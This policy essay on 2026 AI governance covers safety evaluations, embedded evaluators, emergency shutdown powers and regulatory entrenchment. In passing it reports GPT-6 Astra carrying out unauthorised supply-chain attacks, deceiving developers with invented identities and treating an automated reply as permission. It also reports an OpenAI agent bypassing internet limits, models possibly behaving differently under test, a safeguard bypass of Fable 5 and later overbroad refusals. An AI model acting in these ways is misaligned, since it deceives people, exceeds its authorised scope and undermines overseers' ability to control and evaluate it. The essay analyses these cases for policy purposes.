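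The centre also relies on private help to build its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the centre about chemistry that could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a question as potentially dangerous. Scale wants to build more such tests for the government, so it has an interest in their success, but the finding gives developers a specific weakness to fix.

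### Tracing the effects of three evaluations

The clearest documented influence dates from July 2025, when CAISI tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless to an attacker because of the product's other defences. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem. Its account reflects well on its own cooperation, but the company also admitted that its product had been open to attack.

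GPT-6 Astra is a harder case. Before its release, AISI tested whether it would carry out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. It invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission first, received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval. OpenAI still released the model, which was not necessarily reckless because AISI had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

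OpenAI then cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, based on its own internal tests. It had released the model that AISI tested. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports the cancellation alongside AISI's findings. OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the new model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope, which is close to what AISI had observed in its predecessor. AISI's work may have led OpenAI to look harder at this behaviour, but the evidence shows only that two groups found similar faults in related models.

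The British government did react visibly to the third evaluation. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called this "a significant step up in cyber-capability" and advised organisations to take old systems offline and treat any cyber risk assessment from 2025 or earlier as out of date. A senior official there conceded that the advice was not new, only more urgent. The test therefore affected how strongly the government warned businesses, but businesses still have to act on the warning.

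The extra £120 million for AISI is weaker evidence of influence. The government announced it after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites because AI had uncovered critical flaws in the programming language PHP. Any of these events could have persuaded ministers to spend more, even without AISI's results.

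Evaluations have led a developer to repair a product and a government agency to issue a warning. The evidence does not show that an evaluation stopped or delayed a release in any of these cases.

### What the tests can miss

AISI regards "simulation awareness" as the main limitation of its Astra results. A model that recognises a test might hide a danger, but it might also attack more freely because it believes the targets are fake. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

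Time is often short as well. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its release and tested it on five tasks. METR called the evaluation preliminary and did not try to judge whether the model was aligned with its developer's intentions. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. Ten days may be enough to run an existing test, but evaluators cannot spend five months building a harder one if the model passes easily. AISI says its results show only the minimum a model can do. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

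A test just before release can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo's business is evaluating models, and it was seeking deeper access, but the timing of the attack supports its argument.

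AISI and the American centre also have no power to act on a bad result. A developer that disagrees with the result can release the model anyway, and because access is voluntary, it could offer less next time. This gives evaluators some reason to be tactful. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it has the power to restrict a model.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. This could solve the problem of late testing, because embedded evaluators can watch a model being trained and talk to the people training it.

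Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, and this raised doubts about independence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine.

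The arrangement with METR looks more independent. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly object to redactions. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish.

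A separate METR project at Anthropic, which began before the pledge, shows the value and limits of close access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models were low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Under an if-then commitment, the company normally decides alone whether a threshold has been crossed, so a published second opinion is useful. But the public cannot fully check METR's findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

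Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining what was speeding up the company's research would help others go faster too. He also promised new safety measures and an account of where Anthropic stood in relation to its own policy, but did not say that METR's findings had prompted them.

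OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks:

- Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and its monitoring of models.
- Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.
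- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

This is less than Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. He may have a grievance, but Apollo's published terms support his factual claims. OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that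 it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

Apollo's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also restrict what it can publish. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because nobody forced OpenAI to start it, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, so it is too early to say whether its findings will change anything. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if companies give the findings little weight.

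### Is evaluation capacity low-regret?

The direct cost of government evaluation is small compared with the industry's spending. The American centre's yearly budget is about 2% of the computing cost of one leading training run, which Bengio and colleagues put at $500 million. Even the $100 million Obernolte has in mind would be a fifth.

False reassurance could do more harm. In the earlier example of a reporting duty, if each of the five links holds 80% of the time, officials catch and limit a danger about 33% of the time. Suppose the government adds a test that detects half of all dangerous models. After a detection, only two links remain, having the power to act and having the time, so officials succeed 64% of the time. When the test misses a danger, the developer's reports may still reveal it, unless officials have stopped paying attention because the model passed.

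| How officials treat reports on a model that passed | x | Expected cost, excluding the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No tests, reports only | 0.33 | 17.4 |
| As seriously as before | 0.48 | 14.9 |
| They ignore half of them | 0.40 | 16.2 |
| They ignore all of them | 0.32 | 17.5 |

If officials keep reading the reports carefully, the tests are worth up to 2.5 units, two and a half times the cost of the reporting duty. If officials ignore everything else once a model passes, the tests leave the government slightly worse off even when they are free. In that case, a test would have to detect more than 51% of dangerous models to be better than reports alone.

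Better tests cannot make up for a lack of power to act on their results. If there is only a 20% chance that anyone can act on a bad result, even a test that detects every dangerous model leaves x at 0.16, where the whole system does about as well as doing nothing. Developers raise that chance when they fix problems voluntarily, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT Agent, but they are least likely to do so when the fix means giving up a profitable release.

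Evaluation capacity is therefore low-regret if officials understand that a pass means only that one set of tests found nothing. Evaluators can help by publishing how long they had, what they could not examine and whether the model appeared to detect that it was being tested. AISI and METR already disclose some of these limits. The American centre costs very little, but outsiders cannot judge how much reassurance its tests provide while it publishes nothing.

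## What could governments do in an AI emergency?

A government that postpones binding limits on AI is betting that it can impose them quickly once it sees a danger. To do that, it needs emergency powers that the legislature has already granted and a plan that officials have practised.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much delay matters. Suppose officials discover that a released model is dangerous. Assume also that the chance of someone using it in an attack is the same each day until it happens, and that the average wait is 60 days. A limit that takes d days to impose comes before the attack with probability e^(−d/60). This is 98% for a limit that takes one day, 61% for 30 days and 14% for four months. For a law that takes two years, it is almost zero.

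In the earlier example of a reporting duty, five conditions had to hold for a fact to lead to a useful decision, and timing was one of them. If the other four each hold 80% of the time, reporting is better than doing nothing only if the limit takes effect within about 55 days.

### Powers that already exist

Among Western governments, the EU has the clearest power to take a dangerous model off the market, because the European Commission can order a developer to restrict or recall one. The US government has to adapt laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

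| Power | Who decides | What they must show | How long it lasts | How a company can challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | No fixed limit | It normally has at least 10 working days to respond beforehand, except in urgent cases, and can sue in the EU courts |
| US export controls | Commerce Department | That the export rules cover the technology and the transaction | Until Commerce lifts them | Mainly by arguing that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution |
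| US International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | An unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad | One year, renewable | In the federal courts; Congress can also vote to end the emergency |
| Court injunction | Judge | A probable breach of the law, and harm that cannot wait for a trial | In California, a first order made without notice lasts 15 to 22 days; a later one can last until trial | By appealing to a higher court |

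The Commission can also order a developer to add safeguards, but only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer and make any of the developer's promises binding. These steps make a mistake less likely, but they take time.

The American emergency powers act fits AI poorly. It requires a threat that comes largely from abroad, which would be hard to show if an American used an American model to attack a hospital. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026) adds that the act bars controls on "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers. The Defense Production Act is even less suitable, because its purpose is to get things produced, not to keep them off the market. It lets the president make companies put defence orders first and answer questions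 about industrial capacity.

Judges can act quickly if someone brings them a legal claim and convincing evidence. Collecting the evidence often takes longer because the company holds most of it. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI almost four months after the company announced its part in the Hugging Face attack, and accused it of stonewalling his investigation, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

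### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government used export controls to stop access to a frontier model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known time the US has used such controls on a particular model.

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It was the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with extra safeguards against misuse. According to the timeline in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon then got Fable 5 to give them information about conducting a cyberattack.

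On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled the models for everyone (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The government therefore caused the suspension, although it had not ordered Anthropic to cut off Americans. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

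The two sides disagreed about how serious the danger was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the technique for bypassing the safeguards made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the stronger model's full abilities.

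In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which was essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said that the flaws the model found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It also said that no tester had found a method that broadly defeated Fable's safeguards.

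Outsiders could not settle this dispute, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Commerce had sent an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that Commerce uses such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to China, but had never used one this broadly.

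The legal basis was also doubtful. After Bloomberg published the letter, Harvard Law Review pointed out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from everywhere. The export rules apply when someone "releases" technology to a foreigner, but a person who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights or source code. Commerce has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Commerce's best argument may be that foreign developers can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers.

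While talks continued, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 on 26 June to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then added safeguards that blocked some cybersecurity requests and sent them to a weaker model. DW reported that the Commerce Secretary, in a letter seen by Reuters, wrote that he had lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks. After Fable 5 returned, some users complained that it refused basic biology questions and restricted ordinary coding.

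An export lawyer quoted in Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as the cautious choice, since the government stops the possible harm first and examines the technical merits later. That is reasonable for the first few days. It is a weaker defence of an 18-day suspension, because testers could have checked within days whether GPT-5.5 found the same flaws. If it did, the suspension removed one source of a dangerous capability that people could still get elsewhere.

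### The companies' own pauses

The other major halts to AI work in 2026 came from the developers themselves. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

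In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* that the company would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

Companies can target such pauses much more precisely than a government order could, because they know which training run caused the problem. They can also act before the public hears about it. But OpenAI paused training only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and it alone decided when it was safe to resume. No American official had clear legal power to make it stop training or to extend the pause.

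### Proposed shutdown powers

Two bills in Congress would create such a power. One is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). The Secretary would need a written finding of an "imminent catastrophic risk", but could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination.

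A provisional order could last about 45 days and a final one generally up to 90, with renewals, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. The Attorney General could enforce an order in the federal district court in Washington, and the courts would have to handle cases quickly. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who wilfully disobeyed could go to prison for up to 10 years.

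*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. It doesn't say how soon or how likely the harm must be, so the word "imminent" gives less protection than it seems to. It is also somewhat unclear who would implement the bill. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises how little the bill does to set up the office responsible.

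The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Disobeying an order could cost a developer up to $20 million a day (Tom's Hardware, *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*).

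This power would become available later than the one in the FRONTIER Act. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* explains that the department could act after an incident, such as a loss of control or unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. That makes unjustified orders less likely, but officials might have to wait for an attack even if testers found that a model could help terrorists. A loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt, so the bill might have covered the Hugging Face attack.

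Neither bill is close to becoming law. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for safety rules, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain.

California is considering its own shutdown power. After the attacks by AI agents, Governor Newsom told state agencies in September 2026 to work out how to require a "kill switch" like the one in the bill he had vetoed, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting report, published on 18 November, recommends wider changes to the state's AI rules. It also recommends that developers have independently verified procedures for shutting down their models and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's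 *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

The state would use this power only if a company refused to contain a dangerous system, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. This leaves the first response to the people who understand the model best. But a company could promise to act and then delay, so the law should set a deadline in hours. The legislature would also have to decide which official can give the order, what evidence that official needs, how long the order lasts and where the company can appeal.

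### A hypothetical emergency

Suppose a company has released a model that runs only on the company's own servers. Outside testers find a simple way around the model's safeguards. With the safeguards bypassed, the model gives an unskilled person serious help in attacking hospital networks. Nobody is known to have used it this way. The table shows what each party could do under the laws in force in late 2026.

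| | Within a day | Within a week | Within a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Switch off the model or block the dangerous requests | Repair the safeguards and let outsiders test them | Restore the model or withdraw it for good |
| US government | Order the company to deny access to foreign nationals | Repeat the tests and let cyber defenders use the model | Lift the order, or defend it in court |
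| California | Ask the company to act; prepare a request for an emergency court order | Obtain the order, if a judge finds a probable breach of state law | Seek a longer order at a hearing |
| EU | Contact the company and request documents | Require a restriction, if the case is urgent and the evidence is ready | Hear the company's response, then restrict or withdraw the model in the EU |

Only the developer can certainly stop the model on the first day. The American order would work that quickly only if the company, like Anthropic, could not tell foreign users from American ones. A company that checked its users' nationality could obey the order and keep serving an American attacker. California might have no case, since releasing a dangerous model does not by itself violate SB 53. The EU could in theory act within a week, but it has not yet restricted a model, so nobody knows how long it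 would take.

The proposed laws would mainly change the first two columns. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department could suspend the model for everyone based on a preliminary finding. If the developer refused to act, California could order a shutdown under the power its report recommends. The Kill Switch Act might not help until someone had attacked a hospital.

The British AI Security Institute could repeat the test and warn hospitals, but it has no power to stop the model. China's internet regulator could suspend a public service inside China.

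All of this assumes that the developer still controls the model. If it has published the weights, nobody can recall them. A government can ask websites to remove their copies, but it cannot find every copy on a private computer. American export controls would also be a poor tool, because they generally exempt software that is already widely available. Officials would have to concentrate on warning hospitals, helping them fix vulnerable systems and catching attackers. A power to shut down an open-weight model is therefore useful only before its release, when the evidence of danger comes from tests rather than accidents.

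Shutting down a model can also do harm, because businesses may have built it into their products. Greenberg Traurig warned companies that their internal tools and code-management systems might depend on Fable 5 without their staff realising it. A hospital could have the same problem. An order that blocks only the dangerous uses, or gives essential services a few hours to switch to another model, may be safer than one that shuts off the whole model immediately.

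### Plans and rehearsals

The Fable 5 order, which Anthropic received on a Friday evening, barred some of the people who might have been needed to fix the problem. A rehearsal could have exposed that mistake beforehand.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' safety policies focus mostly on preventing disasters and contain little about what different organisations should do together if prevention fails. One reason is that each company pays for its own preparations while everyone shares the benefit. Another is that companies like to keep their intentions vague when they negotiate with regulators and compete with each other. The paper also cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less to preventing a shared disaster when they did not know exactly where the danger began.

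Mengesha proposes a public registry of emergency plans. An independent panel would write scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans, such as a hospital planning to defend itself with the same model that the government planned to switch off.

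Other fields already have parts of such a system. The International Health Regulations require countries to report possible health emergencies within a set time, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents, so they don't have to agree on terms during one. An agreed scale for rating ways around a model's safeguards would have been useful in June, when Anthropic called the problem with Fable 5 minor and Sacks compared it to a weapon.

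The registry could start with a few scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises, so it would cost little. But nobody has tried it. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file impressive plans that they cannot carry out, and that officials might mistake a filed plan for real preparation. Unannounced exercises would expose some of these problems. Mengesha also suggests that openness about plans may achieve much of the benefit without legal commitments, which is plausible for companies that want to cooperate. But a registry cannot replace the legal power to stop a company that refuses to shut down a model.

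### Abuse and safeguards

Governments often keep emergency powers longer than they need them or use them against opponents. In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Lührmann and Rooney studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to decline under a state of emergency. The crises that prompted the emergencies may explain part of this link. A power to suspend one AI model is also far narrower than a power to rule by decree.

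But narrower economic powers can last too. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and his successors renewed it every year for more than four decades.

The Fable 5 case also showed signs of political motives. In February 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to supply a model without safeguards against use in mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A federal court blocked that label, according to Alston & Bird. When the export order came, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Rozenshtein writes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities. None of this proves that Commerce acted in bad faith, but the department's secrecy made the suspicion hard to dispel.

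Rozenshtein proposes a law with meaningful standards and a defined process. Anthropic also wants one, even though it lost its own product. Days before the order, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if independent assessors find its risks unacceptable, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. As a leading developer, Anthropic may also expect to handle such a process better than smaller competitors.

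The FRONTIER Act would provide some of these safeguards, since it requires written findings, limits the length of each order and gives the courts a role. But officials could keep renewing an order, so Congress should also require new evidence and a judge's approval for each renewal. Another useful safeguard would be a duty to test comparable models from other companies within a few days. If those models proved equally dangerous, the government would have to restrict them all or explain why it had singled one out.

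The Fable 5 order shows that a government without a suitable power may stretch an unsuitable one, with fewer checks. That risk remains even if people who distrust the government succeed in denying it new powers. Ordinary lawsuits are a weak protection because they are slow. Harvard Law Review cites a suit against the order filed on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls. A company that loses a product for 18 days needs a hearing within the first few days.

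## Do light early rules entrench the largest developers?

A company with a large legal department can comply with almost any rule more easily than a start-up can. Critics of the early AI laws therefore worry about entrenchment, the strengthening of established firms against competitors and entrants. A law that had this effect might not be low-regret at all, because society would lose competition even if AI turned out to be harmless. It could happen in four ways:

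- Some compliance costs are fixed. A safety report takes about as much work at a small company as at a large one, so it uses up more of the small company's revenue.
- Large companies employ most of the experts, so officials may base standards and rules for auditors on what those companies already do.
- Official approval may reassure customers and investors, who then avoid companies that lack it.
- A light rule may relieve the pressure for a stricter one that would have cost the leading companies more.

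### Who makes the charge

In 2024 Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which both invest in start-ups, warned that the liability provisions of SB 1047 would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. Opponents later complained to the office of SB 53's author that the new bill would mean needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. Their best argument is that rules could deter people from starting new companies. An established developer can pay for compliance out of current sales, while a founder has to raise the money before selling anything and may give up without anyone noticing.

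Supporters of open models can argue that a law written for companies that run models on their own servers would favour those companies. A developer that gives its weights away may earn little from them and cannot see how people use them. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its main duties concern what a developer does before or at release. A duty to monitor a model's users would be much harder for open developers to meet.

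Critics of the large laboratories worry more about regulatory capture, in which an industry influences the rules to serve its own interests. Wei, Ezell and colleagues examined this in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely when a technology changes fast, companies know far more than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. Officials who recognise their own ignorance ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies the rules will cover.

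On the other side, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep competitors out. It adds that many other groups could try to capture an AI regulator, including universities, hospitals, lawyers and media companies whose business AI threatens. These groups would be more likely to want rules that slow AI down than rules that protect OpenAI.

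### What compliance costs

To illustrate how the revenue threshold works, suppose that complying with an AI law costs $2 million a year.

| Yearly revenue | $2 million as a share of revenue | Do SB 53's main duties apply? |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 10% | No |
| $100 million | 2% | No |
| Just over $500 million | 0.4% | Yes |
| $20 billion | 0.01% | Yes |

Without a threshold, the smallest company would give up a tenth of its revenue, but SB 53 exempts it from most of the work. The California Legislature raised the bill's threshold from $100 million to $500 million in late amendments. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that the bill's supporters had narrowed it "to address opposition concerns". Critics of the burden on small companies therefore got much of what they wanted. The same amendments dropped independent audits, which lightened the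 law for large companies too.

The threshold moves the burden to the point where a company's revenue crosses $500 million. A company that keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit needs $10 million more revenue to pay for $2 million of compliance. It might briefly try to stay just below the threshold, but if its revenue grows by 50% a year, it will add that $10 million in about 18 days. SB 53 also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, which gives the company some time to prepare.

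Training cost may be a better comparison than revenue for a start-up that has investors but few customers. At the chip speed and rental price assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million. Compliance at $2 million would add 1.4%, which is unlikely to stop anyone who can afford the chips.

The EU's rules could weigh more heavily on small developers, because the stricter duties start at 10^25 training operations regardless of the company's revenue. A training run of that size would cost about $14 million, so $2 million in compliance costs would add 14% unless officials asked less of small companies.

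These calculations cover paperwork, and safety work can cost far more. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI said stronger security for training and testing its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If a law required similar work costing $50 million a year, a company just above the revenue threshold would spend about 10% of its revenue on it. The case that early rules don't entrench the largest developers is therefore strongest for disclosure and weakens as legislators add duties, such as Illinois's yearly audits.

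### Evidence from European privacy law

The state AI laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on entry or market share over several years. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts what companies can do with personal data, has a longer record because it took effect in May 2018. Fines under the law can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and visitor statistics. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France and recorded each site's suppliers. One week after the GDPR took effect, websites had cut their use of suppliers by 15%. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained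 share. The published version, *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), has the same two figures.

The websites themselves seem to have caused the rise in concentration. It happened whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, so it did not depend on visitors trusting well-known companies. Johnson and his colleagues suggest that a business may prefer a large supplier because it offers a better product or better legal compliance. A hospital choosing an AI service could prefer a large developer for the same reasons, even if the law treated every developer equally.

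However, by the end of 2018 the overall number of suppliers and level of concentration had returned to where they started. The exception was advertising, the category that regulators scrutinised most. Concentration there rose by 25.3% at first and was still 6.3% higher at the end of the year.

The rebound is hard to interpret. Websites had been adding suppliers for years before the GDPR, and there was no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without it. European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided that the law was not worth obeying. If so, strict enforcement would have helped the largest suppliers for longer. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of the research, concludes from this study and a related one that small businesses are increasingly at a disadvantage. That conclusion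 is reasonable for the advertising results but too strong for the market as a whole.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger effect on entry among mobile apps. The study covered 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from July 2016 to October 2019. More than a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the rate of new entries then fell by 47.2%.

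NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell by more than 40%, which suggests that the missing apps included some that people would have wanted. Developers cannot tell in advance which apps will succeed, so a rule that discourages weak-looking ideas also discourages some that would have succeeded. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the lower rate of entry would eventually reduce the benefit consumers get from apps by 32%.

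They also surveyed 650 German app developers, of whom 85% complained of administrative burdens and 48% of additional costs. One in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one they had already developed. The survey reached only developers who were still in business, so it may understate the harm.

The app study has weaknesses too. The GDPR applied to companies with users in the EU, wherever they were based, so it was hard to find unaffected apps for comparison. The study was a working paper and had not been peer reviewed. It also counted apps, not companies, so it shows that fewer new apps entered the market but not that the largest developers took their place.

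### Why frontier AI may be different

Janßen and colleagues assume that a developer launches an app when its expected revenue exceeds the cost of making it. The GDPR raised costs and, by restricting the use of data, lowered revenue. Among the surveyed developers who relied on advertising, 38% reported that their revenue had fallen. A disclosure law adds to a developer's costs but has little effect on the product or its revenue.

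The size of the cost relative to the project also matters. One lawyer's bill may lead a person to abandon an app that they expect to earn a few thousand euros, but it is small next to the more than $100 million a frontier developer has already committed to computing. The GDPR applied to both kinds of business, whereas SB 53's main duties apply only to the few richest developers.

The GDPR studies are therefore weak evidence that SB 53 will keep new developers out of the market. They are better evidence about customers, because businesses can favour an established supplier even when the law exempts its smaller rivals. A bank might ask every AI supplier for the safety framework that SB 53 requires only from large developers. Small developers would then have to write one anyway or lose the contract. A standard template that is easy to fill in would reduce this problem.

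### California's laws on AI auditors

Official approval and influence over standards matter more under two laws that Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors, and from 2029 only registered auditors may audit compliance with California's AI laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

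The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an original version of the bill that would have protected certified AI systems from most lawsuits over injuries and property damage. That version was much more worrying than the later one, because a company that could afford a certificate would have gained legal protection that its uncertified competitors lacked.

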